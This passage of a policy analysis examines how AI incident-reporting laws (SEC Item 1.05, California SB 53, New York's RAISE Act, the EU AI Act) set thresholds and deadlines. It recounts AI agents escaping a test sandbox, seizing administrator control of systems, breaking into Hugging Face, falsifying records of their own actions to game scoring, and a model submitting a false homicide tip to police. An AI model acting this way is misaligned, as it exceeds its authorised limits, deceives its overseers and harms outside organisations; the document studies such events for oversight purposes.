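"Significant" is the word most open to dispute. Anthropic could point to the minimal impact. A regulator could reply that the model had entered a live government process 20 times, starting in May, and that the company discovered this only in late September. The agencies leave severity scoring to future work.

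The only definition that seems to cover the visa applications is therefore in a voluntary document. The task force called disclosure "not optional", but its statement did not define the incidents that companies had to disclose.

### How the wording sorts four other events

AI failures have several causes. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a meeting with more than 400 participants, lists attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The table gives a hypothetical event of each kind, assuming that the company involved is a registrant and that the state laws cover it.

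| Event | SEC cybersecurity incident | California and New York critical safety incident | EU serious incident | Control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider steals a model's weights | Yes | Only if death or injury results | Only if a listed harm follows, though the voluntary code of practice also covers such thefts | No, because no agent acted uninstructed |
| A user gets a model to ignore its safeguards (a jailbreak) and explain how to make a weapon | Probably not | Only if a catastrophe follows | Only if a listed harm follows | No, because the user directed it |
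| A chatbot gives bad medical advice and one person dies | No | No | Yes, if the act covers the system | No |
| A coding agent uses a password it found to open a restricted database, and a monitor stops it | Yes, but rarely material | Only if it deceived its developer and showed a greater risk of catastrophe | No | Yes, if the action is significant |

The SEC's definition handles the theft of model weights best, since the SEC wrote it with stolen information in mind. Under the state laws, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft until somebody is hurt, perhaps long after the thief has copied the weights and passed them on. If a law is meant to prevent catastrophes, the theft itself should be the reportable event.

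None of these definitions clearly covers the jailbreak until it leads to harm. That is reasonable for most jailbreaks, because users attempt them constantly and a report on each would teach developers little. But some methods reliably defeat the safeguards against helping with weapons, and other developers urgently need to know about those. A law could make the discovery of such a method the reportable event, whether or not anyone has used it to do harm. Hoefer notes that the White House task force is looking at jailbreaks as well as cases where the model itself crosses a limit.

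Only the EU definition covers the death that followed bad medical advice. California and New York leave such cases out on purpose, because their laws are about catastrophes. Extending those laws to individual deaths would make many more events reportable, most of them unrelated to whether a developer can control its models.

Whether the coding agent caused an incident depends largely on when its attempt failed. If the database had rejected the password, its access control would have worked and the event would be a near-miss at most. But the agent got in, defeating that control, so the event was an incident even though stopping the agent afterwards limited the damage.

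A law that used only one of these definitions would miss important incidents. Drafters could instead list separate grounds for reporting: serious harm to people or property, an agent's breach of its operator's limits, the theft of model weights, and the discovery of a method that defeats a critical safeguard. A developer would have to report any event that met at least one of these grounds and was serious enough to meet the law's threshold.

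### Near-misses, tests and internal use

Near-misses are worth collecting because they are likely to outnumber accidents. Hoefer argues that they can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, rather than what failed once in an accident. With enough reports, a regulator could also learn which behaviours look alarming in tests but rarely lead to harm. GovAI, an AI governance think tank, has recommended that reporting systems cover near-misses.

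The SEC rule does not require companies to report individual near-misses. It defines a "cybersecurity threat" as a potential unauthorised occurrence, but uses the term only for the annual description of how a company manages its risks.

The agencies' wording, by contrast, is too broad. Almost any flaw in a test environment creates a foreseeable risk that an agent will exploit it, and the agencies advise developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A binding duty with that definition could require a report on every wrong setting. It would be more practical to require reports only when luck or a single remaining safeguard prevented a reportable incident. A developer would then have to report an open internet connection that an agent happened not to use. If two other barriers still worked despite a wrong setting, the developer should record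 the setting but would not have to report it.

Testing needs a limited exception. Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to learn what a model can do, and having to report every success would discourage testing. California's exception for deception is sensible for that reason. But an exception should end when the behaviour leaves the test. If a model in a hacking test attacks a real company instead of a simulated one, the test has failed and the victim needs to know.

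Anthropic's four break-ins show why the word "uninstructed" could cause trouble. The models were taking hacking tests, and their instructions described a simulation with no internet access. A developer could argue that its model had merely followed those instructions and so no control incident had occurred, even though real organisations had been broken into. The agencies list exploiting a misconfiguration as an example of a control incident, which suggests they would disagree. A statute could settle the matter by counting any unauthorised access to an outsider's systems, whatever the model's instructions.

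Models that developers use only internally should not be exempt from reporting. Anthropic found unintended actions by Claude in internal use as well as in evaluations, and some of them reached government websites. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. An internal agent may also have access to the developer's code and training systems, which a customer's chatbot usually lacks, so a failure inside the company can be more dangerous than one in a released product.

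## Judging whether an incident is material

Under Item 1.05, the company decides whether an incident is serious enough to report, using a materiality test that the Supreme Court developed in shareholder lawsuits. The test depends on how much the incident matters to the company's investors, so the company may not have to report a failure that mainly endangers other people.

### The test in the case law

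The leading case is *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). National Industries bought about a third of TSC's voting shares and then proposed to acquire the rest of the company. Northway, a TSC shareholder, claimed that the document shareholders received before the vote left out important facts, including how much control National already had. The appeals court had counted a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because managers afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivial information. It required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important.

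The Court also restated the test as whether the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available, so materiality depends partly on what investors already know. News that users had tricked another chatbot into swearing would change little, because investors already know that chatbots can be tricked. The mix could change a great deal if a model broke out of a test environment that its developer had called secure.

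In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered when an event that may never happen is material. Basic Inc. had publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, and then merged. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The company argued that merger talks become material only when the two sides agree in principle on price and structure. The Court rejected that cut-off and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both how likely it is and how large its effect on the company would be, so an unlikely event can be material if its effect would be large enough.

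In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a company that sold a cold remedy had learned that some users lost their sense of smell. It argued that the reports were not material because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to make statistical significance a requirement for materiality. By the same reasoning, an AI developer cannot dismiss a handful of alarming failures just because there are too few to calculate a reliable rate.

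In all three cases, the plaintiffs accused a company of misleading investors, and judges could examine the evidence years later. Item 1.05 uses the same test to decide whether a company must disclose anything. The company has to apply the test while the investigation is still going on, and outsiders might never check its answer.

### The SEC's factors

In its 2023 release, the SEC told companies to consider qualitative factors alongside quantitative ones, and its staff repeated this advice in 2024. The quantitative factors are effects a company can express in numbers, such as lost sales and the cost of repairs. The qualitative ones include damage to its reputation, its competitiveness, or its relationships with customers and suppliers. Possible lawsuits and investigations count too, including those by state and foreign authorities.

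Some commenters proposed instead that a company should file when an incident affected a set percentage of revenue or cost more than a set amount. Others would have required a filing whenever another law already obliged the company to notify outsiders. The SEC rejected a fixed figure, although it would have been easier to apply and enforce, because some material incidents would never reach it. For example, serious damage to a company's reputation may be hard to measure in dollars, and a theft of information may cost the company little at first but still be material because it harms the people the information is about.

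The SEC also cited *TSC* on close cases. Doubts about whether information is important "will be commonplace", and companies should resolve them in favour of the people the statute protects, who in securities law are investors. An AI reporting law could apply the same principle in favour of the public, which would mean reporting when in doubt.

Under the SEC's approach, harm to other people counts only through its effect on the company. In the release, materiality depends on how a reasonable investor would consider the incident's impact on the company. A company could reasonably judge a failure immaterial even if it injured thousands of people, as long as they never sued, complained or stopped buying.

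### A worked example

Suppose a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue finds a flaw in a model's safeguards. Its engineers estimate a 2% chance that the flaw will cause $5 billion in harm to others. The developer would bear a tenth of that $5 billion through lawsuits, fines and compensation.

| | The developer | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the harm occurs | $500 million | $5 billion |
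| Expected loss (2% of that) | $10 million | $100 million |
| Expected loss as a share of the developer's revenue | about 0.03% | about 0.3% |

An expected loss of 0.03% of revenue looks trivial. Accountants often start from a rule of thumb that an accounting error below about 5% of profit is probably immaterial, although SEC staff have warned companies since 1999 not to rely on it alone. The rule was not written for incidents, but it gives a sense of scale. If the developer earns a profit of $3 billion, 5% is $150 million. Its expected loss would reach that figure only if the probability of disaster were 30%, and society's expected loss would then be $1.5 billion.

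Multiplying the probability by the loss does not settle materiality under *Basic*. Some investors would care about a 2% chance of losing $500 million, a sixth of the year's profit, even though the expected loss is only $10 million. But a company that wanted to stay silent could defend its decision with this arithmetic, which leaves out the people exposed to the other $4.5 billion in harm.

Qualitative factors may reverse the result. Suppose banks and hospitals provide $3 billion a year, a tenth of the developer's revenue, and bought the model because of the safeguard that turned out to be faulty. If there is a 20% chance that they would leave after learning of the flaw, the expected loss of revenue is $600 million a year. That is 60 times the expected liability, and most investors would consider it important.

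This argument contains a circularity, because the customers leave only if they find out about the flaw. A company confident of keeping it secret could estimate the chance of losing them as close to zero and conclude that it has nothing to disclose. To avoid this, a company should assess the consequences as though the facts were already public.

Even then, qualitative factors are a poor substitute for a safety test. Reputational damage depends on what shocks the public, which may have little to do with danger. A chatbot that insults a celebrity could damage a company's image more than an agent that quietly gains control of the servers meant to contain it.

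### Three possible replacements

Lawmakers could set the threshold at a fixed amount of harm. California, New York and Illinois mostly do this when they define a critical safety incident. Fixed thresholds produce few unnecessary reports. A company would also find it hard to dispute that somebody died, though it could argue about whether its model was the cause. Financial damage is easier to dispute because the victims have most of the figures.

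The drawback is that the report comes after the harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that the government would learn little from such a law, since mass casualties are hard to miss. In the worked example, the developer would have nothing to report until the event with a 2% chance happened.

A law could instead set a threshold for expected harm, say $50 million. The flaw in the example would be reportable because its expected harm is $100 million. But if the engineers lowered their estimate of the probability from 2% to 0.9%, the expected harm would drop to $45 million and the company would no longer have to report the flaw. Nobody outside the company could show that 0.9% was wrong, and the engineers might not know whether it was.

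The second possible replacement is safety significance, meaning what an event reveals about failed controls or dangerous capabilities, whether or not it did harm. Arnold and Llerena favour this approach and would base reporting on the information most likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. Their candidates are unexpected events, events that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, and events that expose failures of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but events without either could also be reportable.

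This kind of test should miss few important events, since a new kind of failure can qualify without anyone having foreseen it. Its main weakness is that it is vague. Testing constantly produces surprises, so a cautious developer might report far too much, while a less cautious one could claim to have expected everything. Arnold and Llerena accept that the categories worth reporting will change, because a type of event becomes less informative once people understand it. They want regulators to be able to adjust the scope, and they think a broad duty to report is reasonable as long as each report is short.

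The third option is a list of events that a developer must always report. US aviation has such a list. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an in-flight fire or a failure of the flight controls, among other events, even if everybody lands unhurt. An AI list might include these:

- Someone steals a model's weights.
- A model gains access to an outsider's systems or accounts without permission.
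- A model takes administrator control of systems that its developer uses to contain or monitor it.
- A model alters the records that its developer uses to monitor it.
- Someone finds a method that reliably defeats a safeguard against helping with weapons of mass destruction.

A list of reportable incidents leaves the least room for self-serving judgment, because the company only has to establish what happened, not predict the consequences. But the list will miss any kind of failure its drafters did not think of, and it will include some trivial cases, such as a model that opens an unlocked test account and does nothing there. A regulator can accept a report of a few lines for those trivial cases.

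### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best public case for comparing these tests, because both OpenAI, which developed the models involved, and outside researchers have published detailed accounts. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in an environment it had tried to cut off from the internet, with some of the safeguards in its released products switched off. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face.

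According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began two months earlier. The table shows what the company did at each stage.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another on an internal software service; some reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
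| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service, having taken administrator control of it on 26 June | Took the service offline, removed the access, told the software's maker and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| 16–17 July | | Contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, after it announced that someone had attacked it |
| 19–21 July | Took control of further OpenAI systems | Investigated a new alert, linked it to Hugging Face, told the company on 20 July and announced the incident on 21 July |

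Less than 13 hours after first gaining access, the agents had administrator-level access across several groups of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or its products. It later stopped training the research model that was mainly responsible, and acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

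Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied what the agents wrote and did in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board the agents had made. About 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a general way to cheat the automated scoring. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

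The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. They succeeded in parts of roughly 7% of the records the investigators assessed, always on a small scale. They apparently did this to fool the scoring system, which they wrongly expected to check how they had reached their answers.

The two accounts are more independent of each other on some points than on others. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, but the investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were outside their scope. Their report can therefore support conclusions about the agents' behaviour, but the dates on which OpenAI's staff noticed each problem come from OpenAI.

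### Whether California had to receive a report

California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when it found the link to Hugging Face, a report would have been due by 4 August. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

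Three of the law's four categories require injury, death or catastrophic damage, and nobody had alleged any. The fourth covers deception, and Arnold and Llerena divide it into three conditions that an event must meet together:

- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.
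- It showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The second condition seems satisfied, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. The law's exclusion is narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggests. The article describes the law as expressly excluding this kind of safety evaluation.

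The first condition was in doubt in July, when Arnold and Llerena wrote that the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The investigators' report gave evidence that they had, but it came out on 26 August, more than two weeks after Snow gave the state's view. Falsified records mislead anyone who reads them, even if, as OpenAI could still argue, the agents were trying to deceive a scoring program rather than the people and systems monitoring them.

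The third condition is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena consider an incident with no injuries and limited financial loss rather remote from the mass casualties the law describes. A regulator could answer that hundreds of agents combining in an attack nobody ordered shows a greater risk. The law offers no way to measure "materially", so neither side could prove its case.

Requiring all three conditions also makes the category much narrower than requiring any one of them would. If a developer thought each condition had an independent 60% chance of applying, it would put the chance that all three applied at about 22%. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company may need to investigate at length before it can tell whether its model was deceptive or dangerous. Reports are meant to get that information to the government, so a law should not require a company to have it before the duty to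 report begins.

The state's position, then, is that OpenAI did not have to report. It is less clear whether OpenAI reported voluntarily. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but that does not establish that it filed anything under SB 53. The state keeps such filings confidential, so the public cannot easily check.

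The Office of Emergency Services defended the outcome to Mission Local, saying that the legislature did not intend SB 53 to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair reading of the law but a poor defence of its threshold, because OpenAI itself called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" in a statement quoted by Common Dreams. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law.

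### How each test handles the case

OpenAI is private, so the securities rule did not apply. If it had been a registrant, the incident would probably have been material by 20 July because of the likely reaction rather than the direct costs. The company could foresee that regulators would investigate and that customers would ask whether its other tests were secure, and it would have been right. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states seeking answers from the company, and California has since sued it.

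A more useful question is what each test would have required on 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. At that point the attack on Hugging Face had not begun, no customer had lost anything, and a short outage on a research system would hardly have interested investors.

| Test | Missed events | Excess reports | Room for self-serving judgment | Reportable on 5 July? | Reportable on 20 July? |
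|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor materiality | Many, when other people bear the harm | Few, mostly embarrassing but harmless events | Large | Almost certainly not | Probably, for a registrant |
| Fixed harm threshold | Many, including every event before harm occurs | Few | Small for deaths, larger for financial damage | No | No, at California's levels |
| Safety significance | Few, if staff recognise what they see | Possibly many | Large | Yes, if staff understood its importance | Yes |
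| List of reportable events | New kinds of failure | Some minor cases | Small | Yes | Yes |

The two tests that look best in the table might have led to different outcomes on 5 July. Under a safety significance test, the event should have qualified, because a model had defeated a control in a way that nobody expected. But OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not see at the time how important the agents' communication was. They might honestly have judged it an ordinary security bug that they had fixed. A list would have required a report whatever they understood, simply because agents had administrator control, which staff already knew.

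A list written after reading about an incident can easily be made to cover it, so this comparison makes the list look somewhat better than it is. A report on 5 July might not have prevented the attack, which began within a week and left a state office little time to read the report, let alone respond. The duty to report would more likely have helped inside the company, by bringing the matter to a senior person before testing resumed on 7 July.

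The best threshold for AI is probably a short list of reportable incidents and a general clause for other events of comparable safety significance. The list would settle most cases without argument, and the clause would cover failures nobody had foreseen. Any death or serious injury caused by a model would also be reportable. The regulator should be able to revise the list every year, adding new kinds of failure and removing those that people no longer learn from. Publicly traded companies would still apply the investor test separately for the SEC, but deciding that an incident was immaterial to investors would not affect the safety report.

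### A procedure for deciding

Item 1.05 does not specify who decides whether an incident is material. The SEC lets a company assign that decision to the board, a board committee or one or more officers, as long as they receive enough information. An AI developer should assign it to a named safety officer, with a deputy for absences. That person should not run the tests in question or be responsible for releasing the model on time. On-call staff should be able to escalate an event to the officer but not close it. The person who answers an alert at night usually sees only one part of the problem, and the alert of 27 June shows the danger of leaving the decision to that person.

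If an event is on the list, the officer only has to confirm that it happened. For anything else, the officer should consult a security engineer and someone who knows the model well. Lawyers can advise on the wording of the law, but the officer should make the decision about safety.

The SEC assured companies that they may alert similar businesses or the government immediately after discovering an incident, before deciding whether it is material. Such an alert does not in itself amount to finding the incident material. An AI law should include the same assurance, so that developers do not hesitate to call victims for fear of triggering a duty to disclose.

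Arnold and Llerena list questions that outsiders wanted answered about Hugging Face, several of them from the researcher Stephen Casper. They make a good checklist for the officer:

- How hard was it to escape from the test environment, and had the developer secured it properly?
- What instructions and incentives did the model have?
- How did its safeguards differ from those of the released version?
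- How long did the developer take to detect the problem, and then to stop it?
- Had anything similar happened before?
- Is any of the harm still continuing?

The answers should rest partly on records that the model could not have altered, such as network logs kept on a separate system. A transcript of the model's own actions is not enough, because in one case agents falsified some of their transcripts. The volume of records can also make an incident hard to judge. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long transcripts and gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. An officer who relies on AI-written summaries should have people read a sample of the original transcripts, including the passages that matter most to the decision.

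Incomplete information does not justify delaying a decision about whether an incident is material. In the SEC's example, a company that knows attackers have reached its most important systems may already know enough to judge the incident material, even if it does not yet know the full extent of the damage. An AI developer is in the same position when it knows that a model has entered someone else's network but has not yet traced everything the model did there.

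The officer should write down the decision whichever way it goes. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee wanted companies to disclose the main factors behind a finding that an incident was material. That would have told investors nothing about the incidents that companies judged immaterial, which are the ones most in need of checking. For each event, the record should therefore contain:

- what happened, when it began, and when staff first noticed it;
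- which items on the list, or which other grounds, the officer considered;
- the estimated probability and size of any harm, with harm to outsiders shown separately from the company's own losses;
- the evidence, and what was still unknown;
- the decision, the reasons for it, and any disagreement among the people consulted.

Assessing a company's own losses separately from other people's would stop it from dismissing an incident that cost others $100 million because it lost only $10 million itself. In a related proposal, reported by The Decoder, METR has called for AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers.

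A regulator should be able to inspect the records of events that a company decided not to report. In California, large developers must already send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, under a provision quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Adding a short list of unreported events to these summaries, with a sentence of explanation for each, would take little work.

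Minor events with a common cause need a joint assessment. Signs of a common cause are the same failed control, the same test environment or closely related models, and every new event should prompt a search of the log for earlier events that share any of these features. A third related event within 90 days could require a joint assessment even if nobody sees a pattern. The officer should treat the group as a single incident when judging whether it is significant.

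In OpenAI's case, the notes in May, the takeover in late June and the outage in early July all involved agents misusing the same internal service. OpenAI also reports that the agents that set up a new message board on 8 July had trained while the earlier one existed. Anyone assessing the three events together on 5 July could have asked whether the models had learned the behaviour, in which case repairing the service would not be enough.

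Events that share only a developer should be judged separately. A large company runs so many tests that its unrelated minor failures would always add up to something serious if counted together, and it would have to report its ordinary work.

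## Setting the deadline and when it starts

The length of a reporting deadline often matters less than the event that starts it. Item 1.05 gives a registrant only four business days to file, but those days begin when the registrant decides that the incident is material, which may be weeks after discovering it. Lawmakers writing an AI rule can copy this trigger or start the deadline at discovery instead.

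### Four business days from the judgment

If the officers of a listed company judge an incident material on Thursday 1 October 2026, the filing is due on Wednesday 7 October, the fourth business day after the judgment. The day of the judgment, weekends and federal holidays do not count. If the officers had reached their judgment on 7 October, the company would have had a full week, until 14 October, because Columbus Day falls on Monday 12 October.

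In 2004 the SEC replaced Form 8-K's two deadlines with a single one of four business days, and in 2023 it saw no reason to treat cyber incidents differently.

The SEC said in its 2022 proposal that it started the deadline when a company determines that an incident is material, to keep filings focused on incidents that matter to investors. A company that has just found an intruder often cannot tell whether the intruder read one employee's email or copied the whole customer database. If the deadline started at discovery, the company might have to file before it knew. The SEC added in 2023 that a company gathers most of the information the filing requires while judging materiality. For example, the company can use an estimate of the financial damage to make that judgment and then include it in the filing.

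These reasons are persuasive when the disclosure is to investors, who lose little if they never hear of a trivial intrusion. They are weaker when it is to an organisation whose systems a model has entered, because that organisation can change its passwords and preserve its logs before anyone knows how serious the event is.

Many commenters wanted more time. Some asked for five business days, others for 15 or for 30 calendar days, and a common suggestion was to wait until the company had contained the incident. The SEC refused, although it let the Attorney General postpone a filing in limited cases. The SEC reasoned that the filing need not contain details an attacker could exploit, and that investors' need for timely news justified the remaining risk.

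Counting the deadline from containment would be even worse for AI, because a developer can easily be wrong about having contained a problem. OpenAI thought it was safe to resume testing in early July 2026, and its agents attacked Hugging Face within days.

### What counts as unreasonable delay

If the deadline starts when a company determines that an incident is material, the company could avoid disclosure by putting off that decision. To prevent this, the SEC requires companies to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The proposed rule had said "as soon as reasonably practicable", but commenters objected that this would push companies to reach conclusions before they had enough information.

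The SEC gave several examples of unreasonable delay:

- A board committee is responsible for the judgment, and the company deliberately puts off its meeting beyond the time its members normally need to convene.
- The company extends its internal deadlines for assessing how severe an incident is, in order to support a late judgment.
- It changes the criteria for telling senior managers about an incident, for the same purpose.
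- It adds new steps to its procedure that postpone the judgment or the disclosure.

Nor may a company wait simply because its investigation is unfinished, if it already knows enough to judge the incident material.

Every example on the list compares the company's conduct with its own usual practice. The SEC also said that following normal internal practices and disclosure controls is enough to show good faith. A company with slow procedures could therefore argue that a slow judgment was normal for it, and the rule sets no maximum number of days.

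Outsiders may also have trouble measuring the delay. The proposal would have made companies state when they discovered an incident. The final rule requires only the material aspects of the incident's timing, which need not include the date the company discovered the incident or the date it judged the incident material. An AI law should require both dates, along with the date the incident began, because a regulator cannot otherwise tell a slow investigation from a slow decision.

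The SEC was lenient about late filing. A company that files late keeps its right to use Form S-3, a short registration form that lets established companies sell new securities quickly. It also has a limited safe harbour, which protects it from some liability under the main anti-fraud rule for failing to file on time. The SEC considers this fair when an event forces managers to judge materiality quickly.

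### Updating the first filing

A company can seldom describe an incident fully within four business days of judging it material. If it has not determined some of the required information, or cannot obtain it, the company must identify what is missing in its first filing. It must then determine that information without unreasonable delay and file an amendment within four business days of doing so. Suppose the company states in its 7 October filing that it does not yet know the financial impact. If its accountants settle on an estimate on Monday 2 November, the amendment is due on Friday 6 November.

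The duty to amend covers only information that Item 1.05 originally required. A company need not report every new fact or describe its progress with repairs. The SEC had proposed that companies give updates in their quarterly and annual reports, including on repairs and changes in policy. It switched to amendments partly because investors would find them sooner, and dropped the updates on repairs because commenters feared they would help attackers.

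Other securities law may also require a company to correct a statement that was untrue when made. The company may also have to update a statement that later became misleading, though federal appeals courts disagree about how far the duty to update goes.

For a safety regulator, the main gap is that nobody has to explain what caused the incident. An investor may be satisfied with knowing the size of the loss, but other developers need to know which safeguard failed and whether the repair worked. An AI law therefore needs to require a final report, as well as updates that supply any information missing from the initial report.

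### Deadlines in the AI laws

New York allows 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that this deadline was one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* later repealed and replaced the 2025 version of the law but kept the 72-hour deadline.

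The table compares the AI deadlines with the securities rule. The EU entries follow the act as adopted in 2024.

| Law and type of event | Time allowed | What starts the period |
|---|---|---|
| New York, critical safety incident | 72 hours | A determination that the incident occurred, or knowledge of facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
| New York, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovery that the incident poses the risk |
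| California, critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovery of the incident |
| California, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovery that the incident poses the risk |
| EU high-risk systems, most serious incidents | Immediately, and at most 15 days | An established or reasonably likely causal link; the 15 days run from awareness |
| EU high-risk systems, death | Immediately, and at most 10 days | An established or suspected causal link; the 10 days run from awareness |
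| EU high-risk systems, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of rights | Immediately, and at most 2 days | Awareness of the incident |
| EU general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The act does not specify |
| SEC, Item 1.05 | 4 business days | The judgment that the incident is material |

None of these periods starts when the event occurs, so every deadline in the table depends on the company noticing the event. This is partly unavoidable, since a company cannot report what it does not know.

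For general-purpose models, the EU's voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines that the act leaves out. A provider has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These periods start when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, so it might know about a blackout for weeks before its two days begin.

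The EU rule for high-risk systems addresses the same problem with two deadlines. The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Establishing either could take months if, for example, a patient died and the system had only advised the doctor. The act therefore sets a time limit that starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident, even if it has not traced the cause. Where applicable, the limit can start when the business using the system becomes aware, which may be before the provider has heard about the incident.

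New York's law, as the New York State Senate publishes it, is ambiguous about when the deadline starts. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred "or" within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one did. The law should specify that the earlier date governs, but it doesn't, so a developer could ignore the facts and wait for its own determination. If regulators use the earlier date, New York has the best trigger in the table, because the deadline would run from when staff knew enough for a reasonable person to conclude that an incident had occurred, even if they hadn't yet concluded it themselves.

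California's discovery trigger can be little stricter in practice than the SEC's determination trigger. The 15 days begin when a developer discovers a "critical safety incident", and whether an event qualifies depends on a legal definition. A developer could say that it discovered odd behaviour in June but a critical safety incident only in August, when its investigators concluded that the behaviour showed a greater risk of catastrophe. To prevent this, a law should start the period when staff learn the underlying facts, even if they have not yet classified the event.

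### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through an automated exercise in which it invented tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes how the model reached a page about an unsolved murder with a tip form. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

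According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model sent the tip at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. The police department said its site flagged the tip as spam, so homicide investigators never received it. Anthropic told the department that it had discovered the incident on 28 September. The department first heard about it on 7 October, and Anthropic published its report on 9 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) also gives 7 October as the date the department first heard.

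Hoefer sees at least three clocks in the episode. When designing a deadline, it helps to separate the time a company takes to detect an event, the time it takes to judge it, and the time it takes to notify someone.

| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 18 July to 28 September | 72 days |
| Time to judge and to notify | 28 September to 7 October | 9 days |

The public accounts leave out when Anthropic decided it had to tell the police, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the nine days went to making that decision and how much to notifying them. Some of that time may have gone to the other cases in the same report. Anthropic also notified each government agency involved in them and briefed the White House.

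If the laws had covered the event, New York's 72 hours, counted from the discovery on 28 September, would have ended on 1 October. The SEC filing would have been due on 2 October if Anthropic had judged the incident material on the day of discovery. California's 15 days and the EU's longest limit would both have ended on 13 October, so a notice on 7 October would have met them. None of these deadlines would have shortened the 72 days before the discovery, which made up almost nine-tenths of the delay. Even if a law had required Anthropic to telephone the police within an hour of finding the tip, they would not have heard about it until late September.

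A discovery trigger can reach further back if it is defined as in the federal rule on breaches of health records, which treats a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. Under that definition, a regulator could argue that a diligent developer would have found the tip in July and that the report was therefore late. This would give developers a reason to look for incidents, but it would not itself uncover any. Lawyers would probably argue for years about how much diligence is reasonable when a developer has hundreds of millions of transcripts.

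None of the reporting laws in the table covered the event, for much the same reasons that they did not cover the visa applications. New York's law was also not yet in force, and Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line of models, so the model involved may not count as a frontier model. Anthropic notified the police though none of these laws required it to. The complaint that it was slow is fair, but the lack of a legal duty to report is the larger problem.

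### The case for and against speed

The main reason for a short deadline is to give others time to act. The affected organisation can check its systems, other developers can look for the same weakness, and a regulator can ask the company to preserve its logs. The SEC relied on a financial version of this argument in its rule, citing evidence that late reporting leaves shares mispriced and allows insiders and attackers to profit by trading before the news comes out.

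Short deadlines can also lead to inaccurate reports. Commenters told the SEC that a four-day deadline would produce tentative and possibly wrong filings, including some about incidents that would later prove immaterial. The SEC accepted that this would happen occasionally but expected far more mispricing if investors had to wait.

Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models illustrates the trade-off between speed and completeness, since it found only three of the four. Anthropic said it relied on AI agents for that search because it had so many transcripts and wanted to disclose quickly. It announced the three break-ins on 30 July 2026, found the missed transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and published a fuller account on 9 September.

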